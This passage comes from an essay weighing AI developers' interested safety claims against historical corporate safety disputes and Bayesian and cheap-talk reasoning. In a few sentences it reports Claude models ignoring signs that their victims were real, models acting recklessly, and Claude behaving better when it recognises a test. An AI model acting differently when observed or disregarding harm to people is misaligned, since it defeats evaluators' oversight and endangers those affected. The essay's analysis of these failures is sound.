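Anthropic's refusal to sign fits its business interests, since it would gain if customers had fewer open models to choose from. But it also fits Amodei's stated position. He opposes a ban and disagrees with the letter about security. He could have avoided a good deal of criticism by signing, as OpenAI did. His refusal is not strong evidence that he is right, but it suggests he wasn't simply looking for the easiest position to defend in public.

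### Claims older than the company

LeCun's record is the clearest case of a claim that came before the financial interest. He published his design in 2022 and made the safety claim at Harvard in March 2024, and he founded AMI Labs only after leaving Meta. Meta, where he was chief scientist, was spending heavily on language models during those years. His Harvard slides include something like an advertisement for Meta's Llama 2 and its WhatsApp assistant, but a few slides later he calls language models "doomed" and says that nobody can make them factual or non-toxic. He would have left out that criticism if he had wanted only to please his employer.

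Part of his argument did suit Meta. The slides describe language models as far from human-level intelligence, and a company that gives such models away benefits if people think they are too limited to be very dangerous.

Since he founded AMI, his own statements about safety have, if anything, become more modest, although the company's website makes somewhat stronger claims than he does. We would expect the opposite if money were driving the claim, so we shouldn't discount it much because he owns shares in AMI. But the timing shows only that he believes the claim, and he believed it just as firmly before anyone had built the system.

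Leike's case is a weak test because his interests changed little when he changed employers. He defended language models at OpenAI in 2022 and again at Anthropic in 2026, and both companies sell them. When he left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was willing to criticise a company that had paid him, but he criticised how it made decisions, not the kind of AI it built.

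His changes of mind at Anthropic are more informative, because his interests stayed about the same while the evidence changed. He grew more hopeful as the audit scores improved. His worried internal memo of early 2025 is better evidence of sincerity than a public warning would have been, since he can't have written it to impress customers.

### Reputation, ideology and funders

Reputation can bias someone's judgement, as money can. LeCun calls the JEPA design "my solution" in his slides, and he asks researchers to abandon several popular methods in its favour. If planners succeed, people will remember him for being right when most of the industry was wrong. He had that interest long before he had a company, so we can't rule out its influence by looking at when he made his claims.

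Zuckerberg has long disliked depending on other people's platforms. According to Engadget, he once said "fuck that" about closed platforms. This dislike would make the case for openness attractive to him even in a year when openness made Meta no money.

LeCun has accused effective altruists of spreading exaggerated fears about AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members think advanced AI could destroy humanity. Funding ties give the accusation some basis. Anthropic's 2021 announcement of its first funding round names Jaan Tallinn, who has funded AI safety work for years, as the lead investor. It also names Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which has paid for a lot of research on AI risk. Someone could reasonably worry that researchers, funders and a company with shared beliefs will find one another's arguments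 more convincing than they should.

But ideology doesn't explain everything, because these people sometimes change their minds in the inconvenient direction. Hubinger made his name studying how models might deceive their developers, yet he has lowered his estimate of one of the main risks. Dalrymple is a stronger example. He has directed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which was meant to surround AI with mathematical models of the world and proofs of safety because its founders didn't expect ordinary training to be enough. When he became much more hopeful about the current approach, he weakened the argument for his own programme.

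Open Philanthropy also gave both first prizes in its 2023 essay contest, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini entered, to essays that disputed common reasons for alarm. It would not have done so if it had wanted only frightening conclusions. One essay argued that financial markets were not pricing in the near-term arrival of transformative AI, and the other argued that human evolution was no evidence that AI would make a sudden leap in ability.

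LeCun has commitments of his own. His Harvard slides end a discussion of machines surpassing people with "We should welcome that not fear it".

### Warnings that also advertise

A company's admission is more believable when it could hurt the company's business. Anthropic has often made such admissions, so it matters how much they hurt the company.

The warning in Anthropic's securities filing is less impressive because it also serves the company's interests. In the amended version of 10 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models. Very fast progress leaves less time to find problems, but it is also very good news for investors in an AI company. Listing dangers in a filing also protects the company, because American law lets investors sue if offering documents leave out an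 important risk.

Critics answer most warnings about powerful AI by saying that a developer that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers how good it is. After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, organisations spent two months lobbying to get it. But if Anthropic's warnings were mainly advertising, we would expect the company to have exaggerated at every chance, and METR's November review of its August risk report found that the report had understated how much progress was speeding up.

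Admissions of carelessness are harder to explain as marketing. In September 2026, Anthropic admitted that Claude models had ignored signs that their victims were real, and that behavior gives customers no reason to buy a model.

In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Willison, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Many of them probably own shares that would lose value if progress slowed. But an international slowdown would also hold back their competitors and keep the leading companies ahead, so the signers risked less by asking for one than their companies would by slowing down alone.

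Amodei then did slow down alone, at least a little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, he announced three measures:

- Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into capabilities.

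He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's revenue of $11.5 billion in a quarter works out at about $5.3 billion in six weeks. If the new model would have increased that by 10%, the six-week delay cost the company roughly $530 million, less than half a percent of the $119.5 billion it had just raised. The loss could be much larger if customers switched to a competitor and stayed there. But OpenAI's revenue was flat at the time, so Anthropic could wait more easily than most companies could. It also announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it already had investors' money.

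The pause in general releases may cost more, because it keeps finished products off the market and has no fixed end. The pause would be stronger evidence of sincerity if it lasted long enough for a rival to take the lead.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The small effect isn't surprising, since smaller experiments continue at Anthropic during the delay and other companies haven't stopped training.

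That estimate measures how much the delay helps everyone else, not how much Anthropic gives up. If a company gives up a lot for a precaution, that is evidence that it believes its warnings, even if the precaution achieves very little. But if the delay also sets back Anthropic's progress by only a few days, Anthropic gave up little, and we should be only slightly more inclined to believe Amodei than we were in October.

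## Earlier contests in which firms called their own technology the safe one

It may take years to find out whether LeCun, Amodei or Zuckerberg is right. Some older disputes of this kind are over, so we can compare the companies' claims with what turned out to be true. Four of the best known are the disputes over Edison's campaign against alternating current, AT&T's ban on other firms' telephone equipment, leaded petrol, and the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer.

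### Edison and alternating current

Thomas Edison began selling electricity in New York in 1882. His system used direct current, which flows in one direction, at about 110 volts. In 1886 George Westinghouse introduced a rival system using alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. A transformer can cheaply raise or lower the voltage of alternating current, so Westinghouse could send electricity a long way at high voltage and reduce the voltage before the current entered a house.

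High voltage saves energy because a wire carrying a current I through a resistance R loses I²R watts as heat. Suppose a station sends 11,000 watts down a line with a resistance of 0.1 ohms. At 110 volts it needs 100 amps and loses 1,000 watts. At 1,100 volts it needs only 10 amps and loses 10 watts. Edison had to keep his losses down by using thick copper wires and putting power stations less than a mile from his customers.

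But high-voltage wires were killing people. Rutgers University, which publishes Edison's papers, counts at least five such deaths in New York in the last four months of 1889. The Edison Electric Light Company had reprinted newspaper reports of earlier deaths in a booklet attacking its rivals. The Henry Ford's *A Warning from the Edison Electric Light Company* dates the booklet to 1887.

Edison seems to have believed that alternating current was dangerous. In a private letter of November 1886, he predicted that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months of installing a system of any size. Rutgers describes his motives as mixed and some as plainly self-serving. But it also credits him with sincerely believing that alternating current damaged living cells more than direct current did, and that high voltage of any kind did not belong in wires along public streets.

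In November 1889, Edison made his case against alternating current to the public in *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*. It cited French experiments in which alternating current killed animals at just over 120 volts, while direct current from a 420-volt battery killed them only if the experimenter repeatedly interrupted it. Edison had also seen 168 volts of alternating current kill a large dog. He proposed a legal limit of 600 or 700 volts for direct current. He said he could hardly name a safe level for alternating current and would like to prohibit it entirely.

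Edison was right that high-voltage wires were deadly, and that alternating current is more dangerous than direct current at the same voltage. But this justified a ban only if nobody could make the wires safe enough or keep the high voltage out of homes. Edison argued that neither was possible, because insulation decayed and underground wires would only bring the current closer to telephone lines and houses. He compared burying the wires to putting a nitroglycerine factory underground.

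He was wrong about that. Engineers learned to insulate and protect high-voltage lines, and transformers lowered the voltage for customers. Elihu Thomson, whose company competed with both Edison and Westinghouse, took the danger seriously but did not give up on alternating current. According to *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (Hughes, 1958), Thomson advised against alternating current on safety grounds until he found a protective device for the transformer, and his company began selling alternating-current systems in 1887.

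Edison was much more relaxed about the hazards of his own system. He reported that some of his company's underground wires had crossed near Wall Street, melting several feet of iron tubing and the paving stones for three or four feet around. He insisted that such accidents put the public in no danger, and he used this one to argue that 2,000 volts would have been far worse.

Edison's proposed voltage limits would not have affected his own New York network, which never exceeded 220 volts. But his company had bought the patents for a complete alternating-current system, and he wrote that he had protested against the purchase and stopped the company from selling the system. He could have made money from the technology he condemned. This is some evidence that he was sincere, although he also had his reputation as the inventor of the direct-current system to protect.

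The campaign's most active publicist was Harold Brown, an electrical engineer who presented himself as independent. He prepared experiments in Edison's laboratory with help from Edison's assistant, then killed dogs with alternating current before an audience at Columbia College. In August 1889 the New York Sun printed 45 letters from Brown's files. Hughes reports that in one of them, the treasurer of the Edison Electric Light Company asked Brown to send his pamphlets to legislators in Missouri.

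Brown wrote in a circular of December 1888 that arc lighting could be made safe, but that there was "no possible way of making safe" the high-voltage alternating current used for incandescent bulbs. Arc lamps, which mostly lit streets, also ran on thousands of volts, and their wires had caused many of the deaths. Competition with Edison can explain why Brown treated the two differently, but the technical difference between them can't. Arc lamps were too harsh to compete with Edison's indoor bulbs, while Westinghouse's alternating-current system competed with them directly.

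The two sides, each with a stake in the answer, disagreed about how many people alternating current had killed. Brown put the number at 40 in November 1889, in *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison*. By 1890, according to Hughes, he was publicly blaming it for 30 deaths, while Westinghouse's agents could find only one that it might have caused.

Westinghouse answered Brown in 1888 in *Letter from Westinghouse Electric Co, George Westinghouse, Jr. to New York Post*, complaining that misleading reports would injure the public and also "very extensive vested interests". He later suggested his own safety rule, which would allow current into homes only if a transformer separated it from the main line. Hughes says Westinghouse defended this as a way to prevent fires. It would also have excluded Edison's system, because transformers don't work with direct current, so each man proposed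 a rule that his competitor's system could not meet.

Some of Edison's opponents made the opposite mistake of denying the danger. The National Electric Light Association, a trade group, unanimously resolved that neither alternating nor direct current was dangerous. Franklin Pope, an engineer who had argued well for alternating current, died in an accident involving it in 1895.

Edison's warnings persuaded officials who had no electrical business to protect. The New York Sun's *Edison Predicted It* reported in October 1889 that the president of the city's Board of Health now supported Edison's proposal to limit the current by law and inspect the wires. Brown told Edison that the health department had recommended limiting alternating current to 260 volts, which would have made alternating current nearly useless for sending power over a distance. The campaign for such a limit failed, but the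 city cut down miles of dangerous overhead wire.

New electricity companies increasingly chose alternating current because it cost less to build and run. In 1892 Edison's company merged with Thomson's, which already sold alternating-current systems, to form General Electric. By 1917 alternating current accounted for more than 95% of the electricity generated in the United States. The dispute had lasted about five years. Because each side answered the other's publicity, the public got a cheaper system and better safety practices than it otherwise would have.

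### AT&T and other people's telephones

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T and its subsidiaries ran most of the American telephone system. They also supplied the telephones, and their published terms of service, called tariffs, prohibited customers from attaching anything from another firm.

One such attachment was the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear the speaker. Its manufacturer had sold more than 125,000 since 1921. AT&T told sellers and users that the device broke its rules, and in December 1948 the manufacturer complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated telephones. Seven years later, the FCC sided with AT&T because it found that the cup could make the speaker's voice quieter and less clear, though it did no physical harm to the telephone system.

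An appeals court overturned the decision in November 1956. In *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America*, Judge Bazelon (1956) pointed out that the muffled sound affected only the two people on the call, and that a caller could produce the same sound by cupping a hand over the mouthpiece. He held that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

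Bazelon also noticed that the delay helped AT&T, which could keep selling its own equipment until the FCC told it to stop, while a competitor had to wait for permission to sell. The FCC took more than four of the seven years to reach its decision after the final arguments.

The next challenge came from Thomas Carter, a Texan whose Carterfone linked a telephone call to a two-way radio. The operator at the radio's base station placed a telephone handset on a cradle in the device, so it had no direct electrical connection to the telephone line. According to History of Computer Communications, the telephone company told Carter that the Carterfone could harm the service.

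AT&T had a serious argument. It was responsible for making the whole system work, and it said it could do that only if it had complete control. If other firms supplied some of the equipment, nobody would know whom to blame for a fault. Those firms might also resist network improvements that would make their products obsolete.

The FCC rejected this in June 1968. Writing for the commission in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, Commissioner Johnson (1968) said AT&T had not shown why it needed to ban harmless devices to run the network. The company could set reasonable technical standards and revise them when it improved the system, and manufacturers would have to adapt. The telephone companies had not known whether the Carterfone was harmless, but Johnson did not accept this as an excuse because they had banned it without regard to its effects.

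AT&T then changed its rules to let customers connect their own equipment, but only through a protective unit that the telephone company supplied. Customers still could not use their own devices to send the signals that operate the network, such as dialling. Objectors told the FCC that AT&T was again assuming harm without showing any.

The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the technical questions. The Academy's panel included executives from AT&T and its research arm, Bell Laboratories, and people from Xerox, the computer maker Univac and other firms that might want to connect equipment. Its chairman came from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

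The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) found that AT&T was right that uncontrolled connection could expose people to dangerous voltages, degrade other customers' calls and send false signals to the network. It also found a sound technical basis for AT&T's limits on things like signal strength. But the panel concluded that engineers could specify the possible harms clearly enough for any competent person to guard against them. It said that either AT&T's protective units or a programme of published standards and properly enforced certification would work, and that choosing between them was an economic and social question outside its remit.

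As long as AT&T alone judged what was harmful, its critics had to show that it was really protecting its sales. Once there were written limits on voltage or signal strength, a laboratory could test whether a device met them, and the company's motives no longer mattered.

It still took years to put this into practice. History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE* describes how state regulators used AT&T data to study 1,523 problems with customers' own equipment, and concluded in April 1973 that such equipment had made the service worse. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. The study had made other firms' devices look bad by counting only the faults in customers' equipment, although AT&T's equipment failed too.

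Regulators could also be too trusting. In 1974 Phonemate wanted to sell an answering machine that ran on four batteries. The FCC assumed that four batteries couldn't hurt the network, but a design mistake meant that the machine could do so in some circumstances. Phonemate agreed to put protective circuits inside each machine, which showed that a manufacturer could build in the protection that AT&T had insisted on supplying separately.

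In October 1975 the FCC adopted a registration programme with 112 pages of procedures and specifications. Any manufacturer's equipment that met them could connect directly to the telephone network. An appeals court upheld the programme in March 1977. The court noted in *North Carolina Utilities Commission* that telephone companies bought a substantial share of their equipment from independent manufacturers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only AT&T's own products were safe.

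The dispute lasted just over 28 years, from the Hush-A-Phone complaint to the court's approval of registration. AT&T was right throughout the dispute that badly designed equipment could damage the network, but wrong that it therefore had to control all the equipment. The network kept working after customers gained the right to connect their own.

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead in petrol stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation in 1924 to sell the additive, although doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. That October, five workers died after exposure to the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and dozens more fell ill.

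Ethyl suspended sales in 1925 while the US Surgeon General convened a conference and then a committee of experts. The committee reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban, but its investigation had been short, and it urged the government to keep studying the effects as use of the fuel grew. The government did not do so. For about forty years, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, whose laboratory at the University of Cincinnati depended on money from the companies that made and sold the additive.

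The companies were right that factories could handle concentrated tetraethyl lead more safely, and fewer workers died once they did. This didn't show that motorists and passers-by could safely breathe the much smaller amounts in exhaust. Kehoe argued that they could, claiming that everyone naturally absorbs some lead, that the body gets rid of it, and that it does no harm below a certain level.

To show that lead in the body was natural, he needed to compare Americans with people who had not been exposed to industry. He studied villagers in rural Mexico and found lead in them too. But they cooked in and ate from lead-glazed pottery, so they had been exposed in another way.

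Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across the problem by accident in the 1950s, while working out the age of the Earth from tiny amounts of lead in meteorites. Lead from the air, his equipment and even his own skin kept contaminating his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory. In 1965 he published an estimate that typical Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people would naturally have. Kehoe had measured common lead levels and treated them as natural. Patterson and his colleagues then measured lead in old layers of Greenland ice, which recorded levels from before there were cars.

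Kehoe's research could mislead even if it was careful, because nearly everyone with the money and equipment to study the question shared his starting assumption. A second laboratory paid by the same companies would probably have chosen a similar comparison group. Patterson had better measurements and did not need to find lead harmless.

The companies also told the public that there was no good alternative to tetraethyl lead. William Kovarik disputes this in a 2005 history of leaded petrol, showing that General Motors' own researchers had considered ethanol a promising way to stop knocking. Ethanol had practical drawbacks, since a driver needed far more of it. It was also less attractive commercially, because anybody with a still could make it, while General Motors could patent the use of tetraethyl lead.

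In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol, and an appeals court upheld the order in 1976, half a century after the first committee reported. Health research was one reason for the change. Another was that lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers were adding to control other pollutants, so many new cars from 1975 needed unleaded fuel. As the use of lead fell between 1976 and 1980, the average amount in Americans' blood fell by about 37%. The United States banned leaded petrol for ordinary road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

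### DuPont and the ozone layer

Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as refrigerants in 1928. Refrigerators at the time used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if they leaked. CFCs were not flammable, and not toxic in ordinary use, which Midgley demonstrated by inhaling some and blowing out a candle. DuPont sold them under the name Freon. They were much safer for people in a kitchen, but nobody then suspected that they could damage the ozone layer.

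In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which protects life on the ground from that same light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again after the second reaction, so it can repeat the process thousands of times.

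DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, replied that this was an unproven theory. In newspaper advertisements in 1975, it promised to stop making the chemicals if reputable evidence showed that they were a danger to health. The size of the danger was in fact uncertain. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone, and by 1984 its estimate had fallen to between 2% and 4%. But this uncertainty didn't show that the danger was small, and CFCs can stay in the atmosphere for a century. DuPont started looking for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped at the start of the 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely.

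In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone levels over their station had fallen by about a third. None of the models had predicted the drop. In September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs, and a year later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production by half before the end of the century.

DuPont still resisted going further. On 4 March 1988 its chief executive, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic reductions in CFCs. On 15 March an expert panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

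Historians disagree about how much substitutes had to do with this. In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue that CFCs had become less profitable, that DuPont had already identified promising alternatives, and that an international agreement would create a market for them. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives more weight to scientific assessments and the threat of regulation. He disputes the popular story that DuPont had a secret lead in substitutes, since the main producers had all let their research lapse.

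The two accounts seem to explain different decisions. In 1986 scientists had not yet established what was causing the Antarctic losses, so the evidence alone doesn't explain why DuPont changed its position that September. The company had a good commercial reason to prefer a treaty to American rules that would bind it and not its foreign competitors. That reason applied even without a finished substitute, though DuPont would have needed some confidence that it could develop one. The panel's report is the best explanation for the timing of the March 1988 decision, because the evidence changed between 4 and 24 March, too short a period for the company's commercial position to have changed much. The prospect of selling substitutes may still have made that decision easier.

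DuPont's later claim was right, whichever historian is closer to the truth about its motives. Aircraft measurements over Antarctica in 1987 had tied the ozone loss to chlorine, and scientists now expect the ozone there to recover by about the 2060s. Rejecting the case for controls in 1988 because DuPont hoped to profit from them would have been a serious mistake.

Hydrofluorocarbons, the DuPont substitutes that replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down too.

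### What recurs, and what doesn't carry over to AI

In all four cases, a company started from something true and drew a conclusion that went well beyond it.

| Company | What was true | What did not follow | Who settled it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edison's | High-voltage wires killed people | Alternating current should be banned | Engineers, city officials and buyers | About 5 years |
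| AT&T | Bad equipment could harm the network | AT&T had to control all the equipment | Courts, the FCC and the Academy's panel | 28 years |
| Ethyl | Factories could handle the additive more safely | Lead in exhaust was harmless | Independent scientists, regulators and courts | About 50 years |
| DuPont, at first | The ozone theory was unproven | Production could safely continue | Atmospheric scientists and governments | About 14 years |

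The doubtful step in the AI companies' arguments is often the comparison with the alternative, which is also where AT&T's fault data failed. Amodei is right that nobody can recall published weights, but it doesn't follow that a few companies should keep the strongest models to themselves. LeCun is right that fine-tuning can't cover every request, but that doesn't make a planner safer, because its world model has gaps too. Zuckerberg is right to worry about concentrated power, but open weights may still be a poor remedy.

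The people who settled these disputes needed access to what they were judging. Patterson could collect ice and seawater without asking Ethyl, and the British Antarctic Survey had its own instruments. The Academy's panel depended on telephone companies for much of its information. Researchers studying an open-weight model are in roughly Patterson's position, while those studying a closed one need the developer's cooperation, much as the panel needed the telephone companies'.

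Competition also seems to have helped. Westinghouse, who had money and engineers, replied immediately to Edison's claims, while no company of similar size had much to gain by showing that leaded petrol was harmful. AI developers do attack one another's safety claims, which is useful, but they are less likely to challenge a belief they all profit from, such as that somebody should be building more powerful AI as fast as they are.

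These cases show how a company can be wrong about safety, but we can't use them to estimate how often companies are wrong or how likely it is that Anthropic's or AMI's claim is false. Historians and journalists retell them because the companies' interests were so obvious and the errors so striking. Even if companies had made 1,000 such claims and 900 had been true, there would still be 100 false ones from which to choose four memorable stories.

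The comparison with AI also fails in several ways. Scientists could eventually measure the older hazards in volts, decibels or micrograms of lead, but nobody has a comparable unit for misalignment. Testing a blood sample also doesn't change how much lead it contains, whereas Claude sometimes behaves better when it recognises a test.

A certified telephone also changed little after it left the laboratory. Someone who downloads an open model can retrain it within hours, so a certificate for the original might provide little information about the version in use. A standard for open models would have to cover what people could turn them into, which is much harder to specify than the voltage on a telephone line.

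AI is also changing faster. The telephone dispute lasted 28 years, but the equipment changed slowly. The best open models now trail the best public closed ones by about three months, and developers might replace a generation of models several times before outsiders could settle an argument about it.

CFCs are the closest match for open weights because neither can be taken back once released. But the amount of CFCs in the air began to fall slowly after factories stopped making them, whereas people can go on copying a dangerous model after its developer stops publishing it.

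## How much weight an interested party's claim deserves

How much to doubt a company's safety claim depends on what the company is asking people to believe and how much of it they have to take on trust. We can't work this out from the historical cases, because they don't show how often companies are wrong about safety.

### Testimony and argument

Outsiders had little to go on but Amodei's word when he said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's training delay. LeCun and his coauthors, by contrast, published a proof about what a JEPA learns. Any competent mathematician can check that proof, and LeCun's shares in AMI Labs have no effect on whether it is valid.

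An interested party's testimony deserves less weight, but their interest doesn't make their reasoning invalid. Rejecting or accepting a claim merely because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. Two examples are "LeCun sells world models, so his case for planners is wrong" and "Amodei would profit from mandatory testing, so the testing wouldn't reduce harm." LeCun's formula about errors in long answers fails because its assumptions are false, regardless of who wrote it.

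Considering who makes an argument is not always a fallacy, because most real arguments contain some testimony. Leike argues that simple training can correct a language model's misbehaviour. His reasoning is easy to follow, but one of his premises is a set of audit scores that Anthropic produced. If the scores are misleading, the argument fails even if the reasoning is sound.

Companies also choose which arguments to make. Suppose a developer knows of four good reasons to think its model is safe and six good reasons to think it isn't, and publishes the four. Somebody who checks all four will find no mistake and still come away with the wrong impression. And a customer who can't follow a proof has to rely on someone else's opinion of it, so it matters a lot whether that person has a stake. Knowing who made a claim is therefore a good way to decide what to check, but it's less reliable than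 checking.

### What a company's word is worth

For pure testimony, we can put the discount in numbers. What matters is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the statement is if it's true than if it's false:

odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim if true) / P(claim if false)

Suppose a firm would call its product safer with probability 0.95 if that were true and 0.90 if it were false. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who began at even odds should then put the probability that the product is safer at

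0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

The interested party's claim has moved a person who started at 50% by about one percentage point. If a laboratory with no stake would call the product safer with probability 0.70 when it is safer and 0.20 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 3.5, and the laboratory's claim should move the same person from 50% to 78%.

This calculation holds even if the firm is honest. Its executives may sincerely believe that their product is safe, but if they would have believed this almost as readily had it been less safe, their belief is very weak evidence that it is safe.

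The calculation also gives no reason to believe the opposite of what a firm says, since the claim still raises the estimate slightly, from 50% to 51%. Silence would change the estimate more. The firm stays silent with probability 0.05 if its product is safer and 0.10 if it isn't, so silence should lower the estimate from 50% to 33%. A firm's admission against its own interest, such as Anthropic's statement that its models had acted recklessly, can be much stronger evidence than praise for its own product.

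Hearing a claim from ten executives at one company is worth little more than hearing it from one, because they share the same stake and mostly the same information. If each gave independent testimony with a ratio of 1.06, the estimate would rise to 63%.

If AMI Labs says that planners are safer than language models and a maker of language models says the reverse, at most one of them can be right about a given harm at equal ability, and both are wrong if the designs are equally safe. The same goes for rival claims about open and closed release. A reader who believes every claimant will therefore be wrong about at least one of them, and a reader who disbelieves every claimant will also be wrong whenever one option is safer. If both companies have the same ratio of 1.06, their claims cancel out and leave the reader at the 50% they started with.

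### One good result out of five

A company that publishes a test result is offering more than its word, but it may have chosen which result to publish.

Suppose a test has an 80% chance of a favourable result if a model is safer (its power) and a 10% chance if it isn't (its false-positive rate). If the company ran one test and would have published the result either way, a favourable result is 0.80/0.10 = 8 times as likely if the model is safer than if it isn't. That raises a prior probability of 50% that the model is safer to 89%.

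Suppose a developer runs five tests and publishes one favourable result if it gets any. A reader who sees that result learns only that at least one of the five tests came out well.

- If the model is safer, all five tests fail to show it with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.0003, so the company has something to publish with probability 0.9997.
- If the model isn't safer, all five correctly give unfavourable results with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the company has something to publish with probability 0.41.

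The ratio is 0.9997/0.41, or about 2.4, and an even prior moves only to 71%.

| Tests run | Ratio for one published favourable result | Even prior moves to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 89% |
| 2 | 5.1 | 83% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 71% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 61% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 53% |

These figures apply when the company publishes only a favourable result and the tests are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. If all five tests shared the same flaw and always agreed, the ratio would stay at 8, the same as for a single test. Real tests of one model probably fall between these two cases.

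The reader also has to know roughly how many tests there were, because the hidden results can outweigh the published one. If the other four were unfavourable and the company released all five, the likelihood ratio would be 8 × (0.2/0.9)⁴, or about 0.02, which would lower an even prior to about 2%.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe what may be a case of selective publication. Facebook employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published research by Facebook on measures against hate speech that failed or made things worse. They think the bans were more likely the first measure that worked than the first one Facebook tried, though outsiders can't tell which.

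Researchers can also tilt results through study design, for example by testing for harms more strictly than for benefits. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' wellbeing, they counted a result as significant at a lenient threshold of p < 0.1. When Meta and academic collaborators looked for effects on the 2020 American election, they corrected for having tested many outcomes, which is good practice because some will look significant by luck. One result, a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump after people left the platform, went from p = 0.015 to 0.076. It no longer counted as significant, though it would have passed the threshold used for wellbeing.

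People who look for failures also have reasons to report selectively. An academic who tries ten attacks on a model and writes up only the one that worked is being selective in much the same way as a developer who reports only the defences that held. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing for language models, warns against treating either kind of report as an unbiased census. It adds that researchers can try more attacks on an open model, so its list of known failures may be longer partly because more testing was possible.

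### Talk that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows more than the listener but wants something different. The speaker faces no penalty for lying, and the listener can't check the speaker's claims. In this model, the further apart their interests are, the less the listener can learn from those claims.

Suppose a developer knows its model's true safety on a scale from 0 to 100, and a regulator, who initially thinks every score equally likely, will act on whatever score it infers. The regulator wants to infer the true score, but the developer wants it to infer one 10 points higher. If the regulator took exact numbers at face value, the developer would add 10 to each. The regulator would learn to subtract 10, which would give the developer a reason to add more, so the regulator can't rely on exact reports.

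The regulator can believe a less precise message. Suppose the developer says only "low" for scores below 30 and "high" for the rest. The regulator takes "low" to mean 15 and "high" to mean 65, the averages of the two ranges. A developer with a true score of 20 would like the regulator to believe 30. "High" would overshoot that by 35 points and "low" would undershoot it by 15, so the developer truthfully says "low". A developer with a true score of 30 would find the two messages equally attractive, so the cutoff is 30.

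If the developer wanted to exaggerate by only 2 points, it could credibly use five ranges instead of two. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the regulator could learn nothing from its messages. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that talk is also useless when a speaker always wants the listener to make the same choice. A company that would say "buy our model" whatever its test results is in that position, so its claim has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

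The pessimistic result depends on the model's assumptions, and each of these changes can make talk more informative:

- **Lying has a cost.** A false statement in a securities filing can lead to a lawsuit, whereas a false boast on a podcast usually leads to nothing. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats free talk and fully checkable disclosure as two ends of a continuum.
- **The speaker has more than one thing to report.** Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who earns the same from either. The seller can credibly tell a buyer which is better, and in the example this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, a company's statement about which of its own two models is safer deserves more trust than its statement that both beat a rival's, provided it doesn't earn more from one of them.
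- **Several informed people speak.** A listener can compare their reports and, in some cases, respond to disagreement in a way that hurts them all. This works best if they know the same facts, and AI companies know little about one another's unreleased models.

Shared interests don't guarantee useful talk either. The model always allows another outcome, in which the listener ignores every message, so the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful.

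### Silence about facts that people can check

In the opposite case, a seller can withhold a fact but can't misstate it. Two economists reached the same conclusion about this case in 1981.

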